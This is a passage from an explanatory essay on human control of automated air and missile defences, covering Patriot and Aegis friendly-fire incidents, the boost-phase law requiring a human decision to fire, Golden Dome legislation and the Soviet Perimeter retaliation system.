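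Several layers of safeguards make a mistake extremely unlikely if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each failed once in 100 cases would then all fail together once in a million. But a single fault, such as a missing radio, can weaken several safeguards at once, as it did in Kuwait in March 2003.

### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

On the third night of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 5,500 metres. A US Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado, killing both airmen instantly.

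The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on many different missiles from around the world. The board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met the criteria. Its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to use the procedure for returning without a working transponder.

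The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider air picture. The battery never loaded the codes for an unencrypted friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board believed that the crew's isolation might also have made those codes harder to obtain. The people who wrote the return procedures had not considered the Patriot batteries and their likely arcs of fire.

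The Army's training made matters worse by teaching Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Perhaps the board and Hawley counted from different moments. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have used the telephone.

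It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode, while Hawley's 2017 account suggests that batteries were generally using automatic mode at the time. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but by this it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

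US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is compatible with the British finding, because a crew can follow the rules and still kill two allies if the rules allow it to fire based on a symbol and a missing reply.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery

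Two days later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar in Iraq mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the fighter attacked the radar, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the aircraft's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The attack damaged the radar but killed nobody.

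The board does not state which mode the battery was in. The mode matters less than in the other two incidents because the battery launched nothing and a pilot decided to shoot. But a pilot tracked by a friendly system can, like a Patriot crew, face an apparent missile threat with little time to check it.

### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They let the batteries stay in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

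On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, searched for the missile, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004).

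Under the new precaution, an order to prepare became the last human act before an attack. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the signs that the target was false were clear mainly in hindsight.

Hawley's accounts of the false track also differ. In his 2007 report, the system misclassified the F/A-18, but in his 2017 account it classified something that was not there. Better rules for telling aircraft from missiles would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can produce a "ghost" missile. This would partly reconcile the two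 versions, though he offers it as a guess.

### Why a reliable system still shot down friends

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Critics of automatic fire have to take into account the people these interceptions may have saved.

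The friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per friendly flight or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every one of them had passed a Patriot battery, two shootdowns would mean that 99.995 per cent of friendly flights passed safely. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Both figures can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An error rate that would be acceptable in the war Safeguard was built for, with many incoming warheads, is much too high when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

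The Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links meant to combine data from Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. The Board recommended more operator control.

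Hawley blames automation bias, but he does not mainly blame the crews. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Army had not covered this in training. After 1991 it had also cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. The Army's board criticised the "rote drills" that remained. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

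Operators find it hard to overrule an icon in that minute when the icons have been right for weeks. Hawley thinks that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

### What changed after 2003

Immediately after the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

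With its slower reforms, the Army tried to avoid that choice. It changed Patriot's software, added oversight to the chain of command, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. It also tested a new coordination centre at battalion level, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer manage such decisions alone. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a friend-or-foe check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

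The results were mixed. Hawley's team observed a test of the new software in 2006 and found that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. In his 2017 account, Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, but adds that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

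### USS Vincennes and the reply that people err too

Defenders of automatic weapons can point to a worse disaster in which people made the fatal decision. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. One crew member reported a signal associated with an F-14 fighter, probably because the equipment was still set to the airfield and had picked up a different aircraft. Others reported that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship.

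The airliner was climbing on a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, and Aegis had recorded both facts correctly. Its pilots did not respond to the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed much of the error to stress and to people unconsciously distorting the data because they expected an attack. It also recommended better displays, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Iran's government regarded the attack as deliberate and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims.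 The shootdown did not start a wider war, but it shows how easily a government can interpret an unintended engagement as deliberate.

The *Vincennes* case shows that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. It does not show that automatic fire would have been safer, because that depends on the rule the system follows. A system limited to fast objects just above the waves would have spared an airliner thousands of metres up, but one set to fire at any approaching aircraft from Bandar Abbas that ignored warnings might have shot it down sooner. The case supports narrow rules and displays that do not mislead the crew, which are useful whether a person or a computer fires.

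People also make different mistakes from one another, so a second person can catch an error that a second copy of the program would miss. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS *Sides*, a short distance away, had looked at the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. A second opinion helps only if there is time to ask for it and a junior officer is willing to contradict the captain.

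A fair comparison would need error rates for crews and automatic modes under similar conditions. Nobody has good figures, partly because navies and armies investigate the aircraft they shoot down but rarely count those they correctly spared. The incidents are also hard to classify as either human or machine error. In the Patriot cases, the software misidentified aircraft and people had learned to trust it, whereas on the *Vincennes* the data were right and people misread them. Hawley notes that the human-factors assessments written for Patriot over 20 years never mentioned the *Vincennes*, although people in the field had discussed it widely.

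### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone. The missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site.

The most serious naval case came that December. USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The two people in the leading aircraft ejected before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported that investigators found the ship had also targeted a third aircraft but had not fired at it.

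Much of this resembles 2003. The *Gettysburg* had misidentified the jets as anti-ship missiles. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe system had been faulty for weeks. Watchstanders did not know it was not working, and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The extra warning time that such an aircraft can provide was therefore less dependable than the geometry suggests.

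The order to stop also came too late. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute. A prompt order might not have saved the leading aircraft, but it might have prevented the second launch.

Investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, so the ship does not appear to have fired by itself. Automation contributed earlier by giving the crew wrong information. The Navy found the software fault behind the friend-or-foe problem on ships across its fleet, including the *Gettysburg*, and had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies by the time it released the findings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on human causes, citing too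 little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members challenging a bad decision) on the cruiser.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a phrase that suggested a ground battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported a day later that people familiar with the episode suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. According to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, a single aircraft may have fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot chose each target, and automatic fire did not cause the losses.

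On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area. The investigation continues, and it is not yet clear whether a missile hit the F-16 or whether faulty identification software misled the crew that fired.

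## Boost-phase missile defence: the law requiring a human decision to fire

Since 1987, Congress has required a human decision to fire weapons that would destroy a long-range ballistic missile during its boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning. By contrast, American law allows a ship's gun to fire at missiles by itself. Nobody has yet put a boost-phase weapon into service, but the United States is now paying companies to design versions that would orbit the Earth.

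*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases. The boost phase lasts three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enters the atmosphere less than a minute before it lands.

The long coast gives the defender the most time, but by then the missile may have released decoys, and in a vacuum a light decoy flies just like a heavy warhead. During the boost phase, the defender has a single large target with a bright exhaust plume. An early enough hit also prevents the missile from releasing anything, as Lamb explains in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. But the defender has to find the missile, decide whether to fire and hit it within those few minutes.

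### Seconds left for a decision

Solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner than liquid-fuel ones. The table works through a hypothetical case of each. It assumes that satellites and computers take 45 seconds to detect the solid-fuel missile and work out its course. It allows 65 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile, which climbs more slowly and stays under the clouds for longer. The interceptor starts 500 kilometres from the point where it hits the missile and averages 4 kilometres a second, which is optimistic. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) models interceptors with top speeds of 4 and 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor has to hit the missile 10 seconds before burnout, because a missile gains so much range in its last seconds that a later hit might not save the target country.

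| | Solid-fuel missile | Liquid-fuel missile |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burn for | 180 s | 240 s |
| Detection and tracking | 45 s | 65 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 125 s | 125 s |
| Margin before burnout | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | 0 s | 40 s |

An officer who is already at the console and knows what to look for can decide in forty seconds, but that is too little time to reach the president. Against the solid-fuel missile, the interceptor has to launch as soon as the computer has a track.

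A defender can gain time by placing interceptors closer, but this is expensive. Each second a person spends deciding reduces an interceptor's reach by 4 kilometres. If an officer had 30 seconds to decide, an interceptor aimed at the solid-fuel missile would have to start within 380 kilometres instead of 500. It would then cover 42 per cent less area, so a fleet in orbit would need about 73 per cent more interceptors to leave no gaps. A programme under pressure to save money therefore has a reason to remove the human decision.

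The attacker can shorten the timeline too. If a missile burned out after 100 seconds, and detection still took 45, an interceptor would have 45 seconds to fly and could reach only 180 kilometres, even if no time were spent deciding whether to fire.

The *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (2003) identifies this short window for detection, decision, launch and interception as the chief difficulty. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported the study group's conclusion that none of the concepts it examined would be viable for the foreseeable future. The 2025 study considered an easier case, a North Korean attack with one missile or ten, and still found that building a practical defence would be extremely challenging.

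The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the timeline for interceptors based on land or at sea requires authorisation in advance. The commander on site must already have permission from the country's top leadership to fire as soon as a threatening missile appears. The decision to fire is still made by a person, an officer at the launch site who has a few seconds to make it.

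### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), made the boost phase central because some Soviet missiles carried ten warheads each, and destroying such a missile during boost would stop all ten.

At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials testified that a boost-phase defence would have to react so fast that computers might have to make the decision to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas mocked this by proposing the film robot R2-D2 for president, since it would always be on line. He asked whether anyone had told President Reagan that he was out of the decision, and the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a mistake by the defence provoked the Soviet Union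 into a real attack. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested that technology might prevent the president from making a mistake. Biden said this had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

The senators worried that the defence would fire when it shouldn't, but the best-known technical criticism was that it would fail when the country needed it. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined an SDI panel on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks, though he did not object to military work as such. He published his reasons that year in the essay *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

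Parnas began with a difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, an engineer can infer that it will hold at 15. The same inference fails for software, because a single wrong character can make a program fail for one input even though it works for those on either side. A large program also has too many possible states to test them all. People come to trust large programs through years of use, as users run into errors and programmers fix them.

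SDI's software could not go through that process. The only fully realistic test would be a nuclear attack, which would be over before anyone could repair a fault. The programmers would also have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys behaved, and the Soviet Union could change both. Parnas thought mathematical proofs of correctness would not help much, because a program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong.

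He concluded that nobody would have good reason to trust the system. The United States would keep its missiles in case the defence failed, and the Soviet Union would build more in case it worked.

The rest of the panel continued without him and conceded part of the criticism in its December 1985 report. It found that the contractors' centralised designs required software too complex to build and test with confidence. It recommended battle stations that would coordinate only loosely, so that engineers could test one station to infer how a large group would perform, and one failure would not disable the rest. Supporters of the programme added that simulations and practice against real rocket launches could expose many errors. They also argued that the system did not have to be perfect, since a Soviet planner who could not tell how many missiles would get through would be less inclined to attack.

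Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share tracking data to be effective, so they would not really be independent. Copies of a program also share its flaws. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closer to Parnas's view than to the panel's, judging that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it had to fight a real war.

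Patriot's record in 2003 offers some support to both sides. Its software still misidentified aircraft as missiles after two decades of testing and one earlier war, but it worked against nearly all the ballistic missiles it engaged. Parnas was probably right that a defence's first real battle would reveal serious errors, but those errors wouldn't necessarily make the defence useless. His objection is strongest against a system for defending cities from nuclear weapons, which would have to stop nearly every warhead and so could tolerate fewer errors than Patriot.

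His argument is also a poor reason for requiring a human decision. An officer who approves firing still relies on the same untested software to track and aim, and probably learns of any attack only from what that software displays. The officer might, however, prevent the accident that worried Biden, in which the defence fires although nobody has attacked.

### Section 224

In December 1987, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, section 224 of the act bars federal agencies from planning, paying for or helping to develop any control system that would let defences against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the post-boost phase, the missile has burned out and is releasing its warheads.

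Unlike most rules on autonomous weapons, the law restricts what the government may develop as well as what a commander may do. A system with an automatic mode might still be illegal to build, even with a promise to leave that mode switched off.

The law is otherwise narrow. It does not apply to cruise missiles or to interception while a warhead is coasting or falling, so Phalanx and Patriot are unaffected. Software that had to wait for a person during the first five minutes of flight could fire by itself after that. The law also does not specify how senior the person must be, how long they must have to decide or what they must know, so a junior officer with a few seconds and little information might satisfy it.

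Section 224 appears to still be in force. In December 2024 Congress moved much of its missile-defence law into a new chapter of the Code and repealed several older provisions. The notes record those repeals, but none for section 224. A year later, the next defence act rewrote the national missile defence policy, but there is no sign that it changed section 224. The proposals for fiscal year 2027 don't seem to affect it either. It does not appear among the strategic forces provisions in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, or in the selection from the Senate bill in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*.

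### Golden Dome

For decades the law had little to restrain because boost-phase defence was limited to studies and experiments. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon named Golden Dome. The order called for large numbers of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Congress then provided $5.6 billion for space-based and boost-phase interception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*.

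The U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy* changed to match in December 2025. Until then, the stated policy was to rely on nuclear deterrence against the larger and more sophisticated missile forces of near-peer powers, in practice Russia and China. The new text drops that reliance and commits the country to a "next-generation missile defense shield". A shield against Russia and China has to monitor far more launches than one against North Korea, and a mistake would involve a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

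General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, has described a competition in four stages. Companies have finished designs and component tests. They are expected to build prototypes next, and must then prove them in space and connect them to the rest of Golden Dome. The government will decide on production only after companies show that the interceptors are effective, "scalable and affordable", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

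Officials have said much less about who would decide to fire. As of December 2026, they appear not to have publicly described the human role in Golden Dome, either for the space-based interceptors or for the system as a whole. This is strange, because that role affects how many interceptors the country has to buy.

Some members of Congress have tried to fill the gap. The U.S. Senate's *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from two Republican supporters of the programme, would require a strategy that designates "a clear human chain of command" for controlling the system and its responses. It would also speed up work on AI-driven battle management. The two aims are compatible if software recommends and an officer decides, but the bill does not specify how that would work in 40 seconds.

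Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is broader. It would forbid an unmanned platform that loses communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An interceptor in orbit would probably count as an unmanned platform. If so, an enemy could keep it from firing by jamming the link, and designers would face the same choice between reach and control that makers of jam-resistant drones face. Neither text, as introduced, changes the law.

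Section 5516, a provision already in force in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*, bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service. It also says that "only officers or employees of the Federal Government" or members of the armed forces may make the decision to engage, including targeting and launch authorisation. Software is neither, so a literal reading would prohibit automatic fire by every American missile defence, including Phalanx. But the rest of the section concerns private companies, so Congress more likely wanted to keep contractors from making that decision and wasn't thinking about computers.

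### False alarms and peaceful launches

A rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile for the first minute or two. Both produce a hot plume and climb steeply, and some space launchers began as missiles. The direction of flight helps tell them apart, but it becomes clear only as the rocket tilts over, when much of the time for a decision has passed.

Russia and China together launch roughly a hundred rockets into orbit a year. If an automatic defence tracked all of them and misidentified one in 1,000 as an attack, it would fire at a peaceful rocket about once a decade. Nobody has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, so on past experience all of its shots would be mistakes. Patriot had the same problem in 2003, when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

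Countries usually warn aircraft and ships before a launch, and a program can check a launch against those warnings faster than an officer can. But an attacker could announce a satellite launch as cover, and a country might fail to announce a real satellite launch. An officer is better at judging context, and may recognise that a nuclear war is unlikely to start with a single rocket from a known spaceport during a calm period, even if nobody has written a rule for it.

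The best argument for accepting automatic fire anyway is that a mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. An interceptor of this kind carries no nuclear warhead and destroys its target by colliding with it, far above the ground. If the alarm is false and there is no rocket, it hits nothing. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. Losing a satellite to a mistaken interception, and having to apologise for it, would be a much smaller harm.

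The comparison is too favourable to the interceptor. Some rockets leaving Russian and Chinese spaceports carry crews, whom a mistaken shot could kill. Even a correct shot can kill people on the ground, because it may stop the engine without destroying the warhead, which then falls short of its target, possibly on a third country.

The larger danger is how the other government might interpret the shot. Russian officers might see dozens of interceptors ignite over their territory without knowing that the cause was a software fault. They could mistake it for an attack on their satellites or the start of a nuclear first strike, since a country planning one would want its missile defence working before Russia retaliated. If a mistaken shot had even a one in 100 chance of leading to a war that killed 50 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 500,000. That is no longer small compared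 with the population of the city the defence exists to protect. Nobody knows the true probability, but it would surely be higher in a crisis.

Supporters reply that missile defence reduces the pressure to escalate. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that it gives leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expected the shield to stop a single stray missile would have less reason to retaliate at once. But this benefit comes after the interceptor has fired, and gives no one more time to decide whether to fire it. Stein and colleagues doubt the benefit itself, because they expect space-based interceptors to be easy to circumvent and to provoke destabilising responses from adversaries.

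### Would advance authorisation satisfy the law?

Because there is so little time, the obvious solution is for a person to make the decision early. Whether section 224 allows this depends on what the person decides in advance, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

The law is easy to apply to delegation. If the president authorises a duty officer in advance to fire at any missile that meets certain conditions, and the officer judges whether an incoming missile meets them, a person has made an affirmative decision. The only doubt is whether the officer's rank is "appropriate", which Congress left open.

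It is less clear whether a president could switch the defence to automatic during a crisis. Suppose intelligence agencies warn that North Korea is fuelling missiles, and the president orders the system to destroy anything launched from two named bases over the next 12 hours. That order is a human decision, and a better informed one than an officer could make in 40 seconds. But the law requires the decision before the defence starts to direct fire, which most naturally means a decision about a particular attack. It also prohibits developing a system that could fire without such a decision, and the government would have to build the automatic mode long before the crisis. A lawyer for the programme could reasonably argue that the order satisfies the law, but I expect many in Congress would disagree.

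A standing order with no end date would be much harder to defend. If the decision to switch the system on when it enters service were enough, section 224 would prohibit nothing, since somebody decides to activate every weapon, including a naval mine. The hypothetical order about the two bases is more defensible because it specifies a place and a deadline and is justified by a specific warning. Congress could settle this by stating whether such an order counts as the required human decision and how long it may last, ideally before the Pentagon chooses how many interceptors to buy.

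## Perimeter: the Soviet system for launching a nuclear reply

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union dealt with a similar shortage of time through Perimeter, a system nicknamed the Dead Hand. It let Soviet leaders approve nuclear retaliation in advance, in case an attack killed them or cut them off. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which describes it as partially automatic. Its designers automated parts of the decision to fire, but it does not quite fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system because planners chose the missiles' targets long before any launch.

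### The fear of a decapitating strike

A decapitating strike is a surprise attack that kills a country's leaders and destroys their communications, so that the surviving missiles never receive an order to launch. Soviet leaders took this danger seriously. From 1981, the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chief, Yuri Andropov, quoted in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. Late in 1983, the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet officials feared could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes.

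Suppose such a missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If radar crews need two minutes to detect and confirm it, officers need three to reach the leader, and missile crews need three to receive the order and launch, the leader has two minutes to decide. If the missile takes six minutes, the leader has no time to decide.

One solution was launch on warning, or firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Science for the People, an American magazine, noted that even supporters did not think this could be made absolutely reliable. Another was to let subordinates decide. Successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch (Blair, 2014), but the Soviet leadership found this unacceptable in a highly centralised political system. Instead, it dug deep command bunkers and automated part of the retaliation.

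### From activation to launch

The most detailed early account in English is by Bruce Blair, an American researcher who had once been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A shorter account on the website Daily Kos (2009) gives more detail about the crew. Together they suggest this sequence:

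1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, activates the system. It sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors at the station look for nuclear explosions nearby, for example by measuring tremors in the ground.
3. Other equipment checks whether the station is still in contact with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, authority passes to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. Their checklist asks whether someone has activated the system, whether the lines are dead and whether there is evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers are yes, they may launch.
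5. A buried antenna sends the launch order to command rockets up to about 1,000 kilometres away. These carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending the order to the nuclear missiles below.

The missiles then fire without any action by their own crews, who might otherwise question an order that made no sense. That leaves only the General Staff and the officers in the globe able to prevent a launch.

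The Soviet military tested the radio link on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them. The test showed that a rocket could pass on an order, but it could not show how the sensors would behave in a nuclear war. Parnas thought nobody could realistically test the Strategic Defense Initiative for much the same reason.

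### Could the officers refuse?

Accounts disagree on whether the officers had a real choice. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. On that description, the officers' approval was nominal. In the Daily Kos account, they were "empowered to launch", which suggests they could also decline.

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, replied to Blair in *The New York Times* a few months later and presented the system as a safeguard against a hasty launch. He was also a main source for the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. He told Hoffman that an officer in the globe might well refuse to destroy what was left of the world, and that he would not have launched.

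According to Hoffman, Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, in which a computer would order the launch with no officers in the globe, but the leadership rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, similarly said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the General Staff, had turned down an automatic design. Surikov's interview is among those with former officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog post about the same interviews, cites Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who described the Dead Hand as real. Some of the disagreement may come from people using the name "Dead Hand" for both the fully automatic design and the one that kept officers in the globe.

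This difference determines how to classify Perimeter. If the officers can refuse, the system has a human in the loop, although not a political leader. The rejected version would have had none once the General Staff activated it, and the same is true of the actual system if the officers were trained to follow the checklist without thinking.

### How good is the evidence?

When Blair first made his claims, the CIA and the Pentagon refused to comment and some outside analysts were dubious, according to *Life Imitates Cold War Art*, a news item from the time. But Blair reported that American officials had corroborated key details, and US intelligence had separately recorded the 1984 launches. Hoffman had been *The Washington Post*'s Moscow bureau chief and had access to secret Kremlin documents, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Dead Hand Re-Examines the Cold War Arms Race* (2009).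 The Pentagon study relies on the memories of senior officials interviewed as the Soviet Union was ending. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) made the study public 14 years after its completion.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets could relay a launch order | Blair's interviews, and two launches that US intelligence tracked | Strong |
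| The General Staff or the leader had to activate the system first | Blair, Yarynich and Hoffman | Fairly strong, though Hoffman relied partly on Yarynich |
| Officers made the final decision | Yarynich and Hoffman; Blair describes a smaller role | Moderate |
| The leadership rejected a fully automatic version | Hoffman and Surikov | Moderate, because it rests on recollection |
| Perimeter works today | Statements by Russian officers | Good for its existence, poor for how it works |

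Most evidence about Perimeter's present state comes from brief remarks. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on duty. In November 2018, the Russian news agency Interfax, in an item about an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, reported that Russia had modernised the system. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* gives an English translation. Russia has not disclosed what it changed. Outsiders don't know which sensors the system uses now, whether officers still sit in the globe, or whether Perimeter is inactive in peacetime, as the older accounts suggest. Russian officials have an interest in making it sound formidable, so their statements are weak evidence of its reliability.

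### Does a guaranteed reply calm a crisis?

Yarynich makes a reasonable case that Perimeter relieved Soviet leaders of the pressure to start a nuclear war on a radar warning alone. Suppose a leader heard that American missiles were on their way and had two minutes to respond. Without Perimeter, waiting could mean losing any chance to retaliate. With it, the leader could activate the system and wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions, communication lines would stay open, and someone would switch Perimeter off again. If the attack was real, the Soviet Union would still retaliate.

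But this only works if the leader waits. Blair wrote in 2014 that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning as well as building the Dead Hand. The practice continued after the Soviet Union ended, since in 2012 Russia and the United States each still had about 1,000 warheads ready to launch with some 15 minutes' warning, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012). Perimeter may still have made leaders more willing to wait, whatever the official plans were, but nobody can check because no leader is known to have activated it in a crisis.

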